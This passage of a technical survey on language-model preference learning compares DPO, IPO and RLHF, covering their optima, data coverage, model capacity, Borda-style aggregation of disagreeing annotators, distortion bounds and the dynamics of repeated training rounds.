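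The reward model in RLHF has the same problem, because it minimises the same kind of loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is still more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the data and its scores stay finite. With a finite score gap, doubling $\beta$ halves the optimal $h$. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO's finite target for $h$ avoids the problem. To derive it, Azar and colleagues enter each comparison in both orders. In one order the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and in the other it is 0. For a unanimous pair the loss is therefore

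$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2,$$

which is smallest halfway between the two targets, at $h = 1/(2\beta)$. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first answer, the best value for an isolated pair is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. For DPO it is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two compare as follows.

| Share preferring the answer | Best $h$ under DPO | Best $h$ under IPO |
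|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | none (unbounded) | 5.0 |

A finite target can still be extreme. With $\beta = 0.01$, the IPO target for a unanimous pair is 50, which nearly rules out the losing answer. A bounded target doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 25.1 per cent for DPO.

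### Answers the data leave out

The DPO loss, as we saw, leaves the probability of unseen answers open. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study when this matters. They assume that the compared answers came from the reference policy. Coverage is *global* if there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every answer } y.$$

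For any answer $y$, there is a policy that always gives $y$, so the reference policy must give every possible answer with probability at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large. *Partial* coverage requires the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO cannot guarantee a good policy without global coverage. Their counterexample has three answers, the third of which the reference policy never gives. Suppose that DPO has learned the scores of the first two almost perfectly, but that its implied scores, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, are both too low by a small amount $\eta$. If we choose the scores so that the normalising constant $Z$ is 1, then

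$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\, e^{-\eta/\beta} \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

The optimum $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on these two answers, so their total probability under $\pi$ is only $e^{-\eta/\beta}$, and the third answer gets the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of $\eta = 0.01$ gives the third answer about 10 per cent, and an error of $\eta = 0.1$ gives it 63 per cent. The KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy is infinite, so $\pi$ is the worst possible policy under the RLHF objective. Yet the DPO loss is at its minimum, because it depends only on the difference between the two implied scores, and that difference is exactly right.

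This proves that the loss permits such a policy, not that training finds it. If every answer has its own adjustable number, gradient steps never change the number of an unseen answer, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But language models share parameters between answers. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one gradient step on a single comparison, the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the winner also rose noticeably, while the probabilities of other answers hardly changed. Language models also rarely, if ever, give a text exactly zero probability, so in practice the KL divergence would be large, not infinite.

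RLHF needs only partial coverage if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The policy it returns does at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. Its average score is at most $2R$ higher than the reference policy's, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues use this to bound how far the policy falls short of the optimum. The bound is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference answers times the coverage constant for policies within that divergence. For DPO, the bound has the same form but uses the global constant $C$.

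The result depends on limiting the reward model's scores, because RLHF would also fail on the counterexample if the third answer's score could be arbitrarily high. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but DPO has no comparable limit on its implied scores. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence can be as high as 20. A policy that far from the reference could, half the time, give an answer that the reference policy would give about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exponential growth and therefore have to assume that the partial constant is reasonably small.

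The KL divergence can be controlled without new human labels. Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on answers sampled from the current policy. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO produced a policy with a lower KL divergence than DPO (49 against 69) and a higher win rate (50.5 per cent against 44.4). PPO still does better than HyPO on this task, so the KL penalty probably explains only part of RLHF's advantage over DPO.

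Other offline losses need less coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two variants of DPO whose guarantees depend only on how well the data cover a single target policy. One adds a different divergence penalty, and the other adds supervised fine-tuning. The paper also proves a similar guarantee for its own method in the tabular setting. The negative result therefore applies to the DPO and IPO losses, not to offline learning in general.

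Shared parameters can also make up for answers missing from the data. In a log-linear model, the data need to cover the directions in which features vary, not every text. Song and colleagues construct a dataset that never includes the best answer, and prove that DPO can still shift probability towards it without raising the probability of any answer in the data.

### Policies and reward models that are too small

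More data cannot help a model reach an optimum it cannot represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO under unlimited data and exact optimisation, but with restricted sets of reward models and policies. They evaluate the resulting policies on the RLHF objective, using the true scores.

One of their examples has two good answers, which score 1, and one bad answer, which scores 0. The reference policy is uniform. The policy being trained is log-linear, and the bad answer's features are the average of the good answers' features. The bad answer's log-probability is therefore always midway between those of the good answers, so the policy can make the bad answer less likely only by strongly favouring one good answer over the other.

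The DPO loss is lowest when the policy favours neither good answer. Favouring one improves the prediction that it beats the bad answer, but worsens the same prediction for the other good answer by at least as much. It also wrongly predicts a preference between the two good answers. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy and gives the bad answer a third of the time, for any $\beta$.

RLHF first learns the scores, which the reward model can represent exactly, and then searches for the best available policy. Because the good answers have equal scores, abandoning one of them reduces the objective only through the KL term. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy almost always gives one good answer, and it gives the bad answer about once in 20,000 responses. Its value under the RLHF objective is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO's uniform policy.

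If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, and the policy can take any form, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO can now fit the preferences exactly and reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues report these results for all the combinations:

| Can the reward model represent the true scores? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Outcome |
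|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | RLHF and offline DPO tie if the reward models match the policies' implied scores, and online DPO can then beat both; otherwise either RLHF or DPO can win |

Online DPO can help in the last case because sampling from the current policy makes the fit more accurate on the answers the policy gives. Offline training spreads the policy's limited capacity over all the answers in the dataset.

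Shi and colleagues also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with another model supplying the true scores. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they instead froze most of the reward model. RLHF used the true scores in the first test, so that result shows the value of a perfect reward model, not of one learned from comparisons.

In practice, the policy may be more likely than the reward model to be too small. A reward model scores a finished text, but a policy writes one token at a time, so its probabilities for the first token must already reflect how good each possible continuation would be and how likely the reference policy is to produce it. Shi and colleagues show that this can also make DPO need more data. They construct a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the score of the first token. With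 $n$ comparisons, a reward model trained to rely on few features has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. Ignoring constants, the reward model's bound is smaller only while $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, which is about 1.1 million comparisons for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$.

### Must the optimum rank the preferred answer first?

Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF has a condition that earlier work overlooked. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$, which is positive when the policy gives the preferred answer more often than the other. At the RLHF optimum,

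$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

According to their theorem, the two methods are equivalent if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*} > 0$ for every recorded pair. The condition fails when the reference policy gives the worse answer a much higher probability than the better one and $\beta$ is large enough to keep it higher.

We can test the claim on a case from the earlier table of optimal probabilities: scores 1 apart, a reference probability of 10 per cent for the better answer, and $\beta = 0.5$. The RLHF optimum there is 45 per cent, so the condition fails. With Bradley–Terry labels, which favour the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the average DPO loss is

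$$-0.73\log\sigma(0.5h) - 0.27\log\sigma(-0.5h),$$

which is smallest at $h = 2$. This multiplies the better answer's odds by $e^2$, from 1 to 9 up to about 0.82 to 1, so DPO also gives it 45 per cent of the time. The two methods agree even though the condition fails.

The proof goes wrong because it treats the labels inconsistently. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues use Bradley–Terry probabilities, under which either answer may win. To show that it is necessary, they start from the RLHF optimum, shift some probability from the recorded loser to the recorded winner, and conclude that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the comparisons that the recorded winner won. In the example above, the loss on the other 27 per cent would rise by more than it fell on the rest. This step also doesn't use the assumption that the condition fails, so it would work equally well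 for any pair and would imply that DPO and RLHF never agree.

With consistent labels, the condition makes no difference. If the winner is random, DPO and RLHF have the same population optimum. If the same answer always wins but its true score lead is finite, DPO has no finite optimum but RLHF with the true scores does, whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that DPO's change of variables is valid whichever answer the optimum favours. Their argument that the objectives differ relies on DPO pushing $\delta_\pi$ to infinity, which happens only with unanimous labels.

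They also describe a region in which they say DPO can get stuck. It contains the policies with

$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} < \delta_\pi < 0,$$

which have moved towards the preferred answer but still give it less often than the other. Within this region the DPO loss is lower than at the start, so a falling loss does not show that the policy ranks the pair correctly. The gradient on a recorded comparison also weakens as the policy improves. Its weight is $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which starts at 0.5. If $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.27 when the policy reaches the edge of the region. If $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -47$, it has fallen to 0.009, so progress can be very slow. But in the tabular setting nothing traps the policy permanently. With unanimous labels, the gradient always points out of the region. With Bradley–Terry labels, the policy stops inside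 it only if the RLHF optimum is there too.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in one dataset violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ was 47, while the score gap divided by $\beta$ averaged only 0.2. The 45.5 per cent is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the losing text the higher probability, and that share depends heavily on the lengths of the two texts. The average score gap was 0.02, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that annotators split about 50.5 to 49.5, so the scores are probably on some other scale.

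One point about the objective still holds. A KL penalty can leave the preferred answer less likely than its rival, and DPO inherits this from RLHF. Developers who want the preferred answer to be more likely need a different objective. Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the DPO loss, which keeps the gradient large for longer. To test it, they first fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20 to 40 per cent of the data, then trained it on the remaining comparisons. Its length-adjusted win rate was 15 to 17 per cent with DPO and 24 to 28 per cent with the margin. The margin may therefore help when the reference policy is poor, although the theorem does not explain why.

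### Why online training often does better

If a reward model learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Neither can the labels it gives to new answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) starts from this observation and asks why online training still tends to beat offline training. (The puzzle would not arise if people labelled the new answers, because their labels would add information.)

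The paper proves that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima if the reward models can represent exactly the scores that the policies imply, optimisation is exact, and the policies can represent the solutions of the unrestricted problem. This holds regardless of coverage. It does not contradict the counterexample of Song and colleagues, which limits the reward model's scores but not the policy's implied scores, so the two sets of scores differ.

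To keep the two kinds of training as similar as possible, the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, the same human comparisons of summaries and the same DPO loss for both. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, and made a new pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with ones written by people.

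| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| One pass of offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

Online DPO, started from the supervised model, took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training does not explain the difference. The researchers also present evidence that better regularisation, easier optimisation or more data for the reward model cannot fully explain it.

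Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple scoring rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning finds a policy that scores well under that rule. The search is therefore limited to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy.

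If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. In one test the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent. In another, the score measured overlap with a hidden human-written summary, so judging an answer required knowing that summary. Online training gave no improvement in that test (0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO).

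Both results fit the prediction, but both could have other explanations. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage theorem therefore also predicts a smaller advantage. In the hidden-summary test, the reward model may be too inaccurate to help because it cannot see the hidden text. The comparison of reward-model sizes is more direct evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them, though it comes from a single task.

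## Proofs for annotators who disagree: which answer wins

One round of training can have a definite optimum even when annotators disagree in ways that no single score can reproduce. Which answer the optimum favours depends on how the method averages conflicting choices and which answers the annotators compared. We can isolate these effects by assuming that comparisons are unlimited, each answer to a prompt has its own adjustable score, and the policy can take any form. Under these assumptions, RLHF and DPO still share an optimum because both fit the choices with the same loss.

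### A Bradley–Terry fit follows the average win rate

Let $\mu$ be a distribution over answers, and suppose that both answers in each comparison come independently from $\mu$. The Borda score of an answer is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from $\mu$:

$$B(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, P(y \succ z),$$

where an answer that meets itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if all pairs are equally likely, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a version for any $\mu$.

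The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

The fitted model therefore predicts every answer's average win rate correctly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score. If the loss has no finite minimum, adding a small penalty on large scores gives it one, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still follow the Borda order. Because RLHF multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the Borda order applies to the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, not to $\pi(y)$ itself.

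The theorem relies on every answer having its own score. In that case, if every annotator ranks one answer above another, the fit does too, because the first answer has the higher Borda score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and others that when scores are weighted sums of features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. In the proof's example, the two answers have almost identical features, so the comparison between them has little effect on the weights, and other comparisons determine their order.

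### A majority favourite that comes second

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to each rival. But if a colour earns one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, red wins with 7 points, while blue gets 6 and green 2.

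If all pairs are equally common in the data, red's fitted Bradley–Terry score is 0.31 higher than blue's, and blue's is 1.24 higher than green's.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first colour | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

The fit ranks red above blue, although the majority prefers blue. This happens because red's single score has to match its average win rate against blue and green, and red beats green by a larger margin than blue does. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, RLHF then gives red about 95 per cent of the time.

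Now remove green from the list. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but the fit now puts blue ahead, and the optimal policy gives blue 98 per cent of the time. More generally,

$$B(\text{red}) - B(\text{blue}) = 0.5\,\mu(\text{green}) - 0.1,$$

so red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Hardly anyone wants green, yet its frequency in the data decides the winner.

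That frequency may be an accident of sampling. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out. If the list contains three wordings of blue, two of red and one of green, all equally likely, green's share is a sixth and blue comes first. Annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three blue voters falsely claim to like green more than red, blue keeps its 6 points while green rises to 5 and red falls to 4.

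Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which social-choice theorists call the *Copeland rule*. Under this rule, blue comes first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and others that RLHF also satisfies Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each pair. This fits the Borda theorem: with one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so an answer that won all its comparisons has the highest average win rate. But the recorded winner may not be the population's winner. If a different randomly chosen voter labels each pair of colours, red wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and blue wins both of its comparisons only 36 per cent. Otherwise, the labels form a cycle.

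### IPO and the choice of opponents

IPO also favours answers with high Borda scores. The win rate in its objective is the policy's average Borda score, so $B(y)$ takes the place of the reward in the earlier formula for the optimum:

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp(P\mu/\beta), \qquad (P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j .$$

Here $P$ is the preference matrix, and $(P\mu)_i$ is the Borda score of answer $i$. Borda scores differ by less than 1, so IPO is often less extreme than RLHF at the same $\beta$. In the colour example with $\beta = 0.1$, IPO gives red 65 per cent of the time, blue 33 per cent and green 2 per cent.

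A cycle shows how much can depend on $\mu$. Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 80 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 80 per cent prefer 3 to 1. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$. With uniform sampling, every answer has a Borda score of 1/2, and training leaves the policy unchanged. If answer 1 makes up 60 per cent of the samples and the others 20 per cent each, the optimum changes completely:

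| Answer | Share of samples | Borda score | IPO optimum | RLHF and DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.38 | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.62 | 72% | 99.3% |

Answer 3 does best because it beats the most common opponent. If answer 2 were the most common, answer 1 would do best. Collecting more comparisons from the same $\mu$ would not change this, because the results in the table are already for unlimited data. If the new policy supplies the next round's answers, answer 2 gains the advantage, and the policies can cycle, as in the earlier example with three annotators.

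Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every $\mu$ that covers all answers if and only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. IPO's optimum can depend on $\mu$ even when the model holds. Suppose two good answers have scores 1 apart, and both almost always beat a large number of junk answers. If the samples consist only of the good answers, in equal numbers, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 10. If 90 per cent of the samples are junk, it multiplies them by only about 1.3, because the two good answers then have nearly the same average win rate. DPO at the same $\beta$ multiplies them by about 22,000 in both cases. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting samples towards the better answers makes IPO's policy more concentrated.

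### Can better sampling rescue the majority's choice?

Chen and colleagues also show that, with a uniform reference policy, no sampling distribution fixed in advance can guarantee that IPO ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. For any such distribution, they construct preferences in which one answer narrowly beats all the others, but a second answer beats a third by such a wide margin that its average win rate is higher than the winner's. With uniform sampling over three answers, the Condorcet winner gets 58 per cent against each rival, while the second answer gets 92 per cent against the third. Their Borda scores are 0.56 for the Condorcet winner and 0.61 for the second answer.

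If the sampling distribution can depend on the preferences, there is always one that gives the Condorcet winner the highest Borda score. Suppose nearly all the samples are the Condorcet winner. The winner is then compared mostly with itself, so its Borda score is close to 1/2. Every other answer is compared mostly with the winner and loses, so its Borda score is below 1/2. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for cases with no Condorcet winner: some sampling distribution gives every answer in the *Smith set* a higher probability than any answer outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside the group.

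But developers would have to know the winner before they collect the data. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from early comparisons, and argue that people and well-trained models tend to produce better answers more often anyway. This may help, but in the colour example blue wins only if green is rare, and a model that gives mostly red would meet that condition as well as one that gives mostly blue.

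Getting the whole order right can be impossible. Suppose that majorities prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, with these percentages:

| Share preferring the row to the column | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | | | 60% |

For every pair of answers, the majority agrees with the order 1, 2, 3, 4. But $B(1)$ exceeds $B(2)$ only if answers 1 and 2 make up more than half of the samples, and $B(3)$ exceeds $B(4)$ only if answers 3 and 4 do, so the two inequalities cannot both hold. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for some preferences of this kind, no sampling distribution preserves the order.

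IPO never reverses the order of the answers, regardless of sampling, if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that when $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the majority for $i$ over $k$ is at least as large as the majorities for $i$ over $j$ and for $j$ over $k$. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, and so do some others. The preferences in the table above do not, because 80 per cent prefer 2 to 3 but only 70 per cent prefer 1 to 3. When the property holds, a higher-ranked answer does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average is at least as high whatever the mix of opponents.

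The Borda theorem extends these conclusions about ranking to RLHF and DPO whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum. Their practical importance depends on how often real preferences violate strong transitivity. Preferences can violate it without forming a cycle, so counting only cycles would understate how often this happens.

### The case for the average win rate

Red may be the right winner in the colour example. Every voter ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Borda as rewarding broad acceptability instead of bare majorities, so Borda favours compromises over polarising answers. If the three blue voters only slightly prefer blue to red and the other two strongly dislike blue, most people would probably call red the better choice for the group.

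The same property can favour bland answers that nobody minds over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. How broadly acceptable an answer looks also depends on which alternatives are listed. Red looks broadly acceptable partly because the alternatives include green, which three voters rank last. Developers rarely choose Borda count deliberately. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning objectives implement it even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

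Another defence is that Borda sometimes agrees with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility if the annotators' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions are plausible if disagreement is mostly careless error, but less so if an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises mostly high-income students on university admissions. Most of them would prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information, although it is worth a great deal to the minority who need it.

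With uniform sampling, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. Percentiles don't measure how strongly anyone feels, which reduces the influence of people with extreme preferences. This protects against fanatics but can also harm people with urgent needs.

Judgements can also conflict because annotators were given different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52 per cent for one trained only on helpfulness. This shows that combining the criteria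 affects how the model ranks answers, but it is weak evidence for Borda in particular, because many ways of averaging the criteria would produce an intermediate figure.

### How much average utility training can lose

Comparisons may not reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose that in one population, half the annotators like answer A 3 points more than answer B, and the other half like it 1 point less. In a second population, half like A 1 point more than B, and half like it 3 points less. If everyone always picks the answer they like more, both populations split 50–50, although A is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices.

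Choices are more informative if people with weak preferences sometimes pick the other answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user assigns every answer $y$ a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The constant $k$, which is unrelated to the KL weight $\beta$, measures how reliably users choose the answer they like more. The population as a whole generally does not follow a Bradley–Terry model, even though each user does.

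They define a method's *distortion* as the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method returns. They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. The bounds involve the quantity

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

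which is close to 1 for small $k$ and close to $k/2$ for large $k$. If users choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and $D(k)$ is about 2.34.

No method can guarantee a distortion below $D(k)$ when each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers. For example, let $k = 4.6$ and suppose that 2.3 per cent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special answer, while the second leans very slightly against it. These effects cancel, so each answer is equally likely to win any comparison, and the data can't be used to identify the special answer. Yet the special answer's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. The loss occurs because the logistic curve is steepest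 at zero, so weak preferences affect the vote more per unit of utility than strong ones.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with methods that seek a Nash equilibrium, which achieve the best possible bound:

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF and DPO | Distortion of Nash-equilibrium methods |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | At most $D(k)^2$; at least about $k$ when $k$ is large | $D(k)$ |
| KL limit, answers in a pair drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with $k$ | $D(k)$ |
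| KL limit, any distribution over pairs | No finite bound | $D(k)$ |

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. At $k = 4.6$, the upper bound $D(k)^2$ is about 5.5, so the policy's average utility is at least 18 per cent of the best achievable.

A KL limit can make the outcome much worse if the policy cannot use the answers that appear in most comparisons. Suppose that nearly every comparison involves answer $c$, but the reference policy almost never gives $c$ and splits its probability between $a$ and $b$. Most users give $c$ a utility of 1, $a$ a utility of $1/k$ and $b$ a utility of 0. A tiny minority gives $b$ a utility of 1 and the other two 0. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but the minority's votes can make $b$ lose slightly less often than $a$. The reward model then scores $b$ above $a$, and a policy that can only choose between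 them moves almost entirely to $b$. With $k = 10$, a minority of about 1 user in 6,000 is enough, and the average utility of $a$ is then about 600 times that of $b$.

This example depends on a severe mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is under a KL limit when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. All the figures are worst cases over possible populations, not estimates for real ones.

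One way to reduce distortion is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that the developer knows which of several, possibly overlapping, groups each user belongs to. They construct a single policy that uses this information and, as the data grow, has a distortion of at most $D(k)$ within every group. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, if the KL limit allows the policy to give it. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a Nash-equilibrium method that offered everyone the same mixture.

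## Repeated training rounds: proofs and simulations of settling, oscillation and collapse

The optimal policy in one round of training depends on which answers annotators compared. If each new policy supplies the answers for the next round, the optimum changes from round to round. Chen and colleagues analyse this process over many rounds, with each round solved exactly.

### How one round feeds the next

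Their model fixes one prompt, a finite list of answers and a preference matrix $P$. Two settings control how much the current policy $\pi_t$ influences the next round. The share $\alpha$ says how far it replaces the original reference policy:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ every round uses the original reference, and with $\alpha = 1$ every round uses the latest policy. The share $\lambda$ says how many of the compared answers come from the current policy:

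$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed source such as an old dataset. Such mixing has a precedent in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which proposed generating the data with a regularised version of the policy to improve on pure self-play.

Annotators then compare unlimited pairs drawn from $\mu_t$, and the learner finds the IPO optimum. Substituting both mixtures into the one-round formula gives

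$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\exp(P\mu_t/\beta).$$

(Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL weight. Here it is the weight itself.) For two answers $i$ and $j$, let $\ell_t = \log(\pi_t(i)/\pi_t(j))$ be their log-odds. Then

$$\ell_{t+1} = \alpha\,\ell_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{ref}} + \frac{(P\mu_t)_i - (P\mu_t)_j}{\beta}.$$

Each round therefore averages the old log-odds with the reference policy's, then adds $1/\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' win rates.

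### Why a cycle makes the policy rotate

Suppose a share $\tfrac12 + a$ of annotators prefer answer 1 to 2, the same share prefer 2 to 3, and the same share prefer 3 to 1. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ be uniform. If the policy is uniform too, every answer wins half its comparisons, and another round changes nothing. To see whether a nearby policy returns to this point, write $\pi_t = (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13) + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small and its entries sum to zero.

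The deviation changes the log-probabilities by about $3\delta_t$, of which the next round keeps $3\alpha\delta_t$. It also changes the win rates by $\lambda A\delta_t$, where

$$A\delta = a\,(\delta_2-\delta_3,\;\; \delta_3-\delta_1,\;\; \delta_1-\delta_2),$$

and the update divides this by $\beta$. Near the uniform policy, a small change in log-probabilities becomes a third as large when converted back to probabilities. Together,

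$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \alpha\,\delta_t + \frac{\lambda}{3\beta}\,A\delta_t.$$

The vector $A\delta$ is always at right angles to $\delta$, and it is $\sqrt3\,a$ times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared length of the deviation by $\alpha^2 + a^2\lambda^2/(3\beta^2)$. The uniform policy is therefore unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

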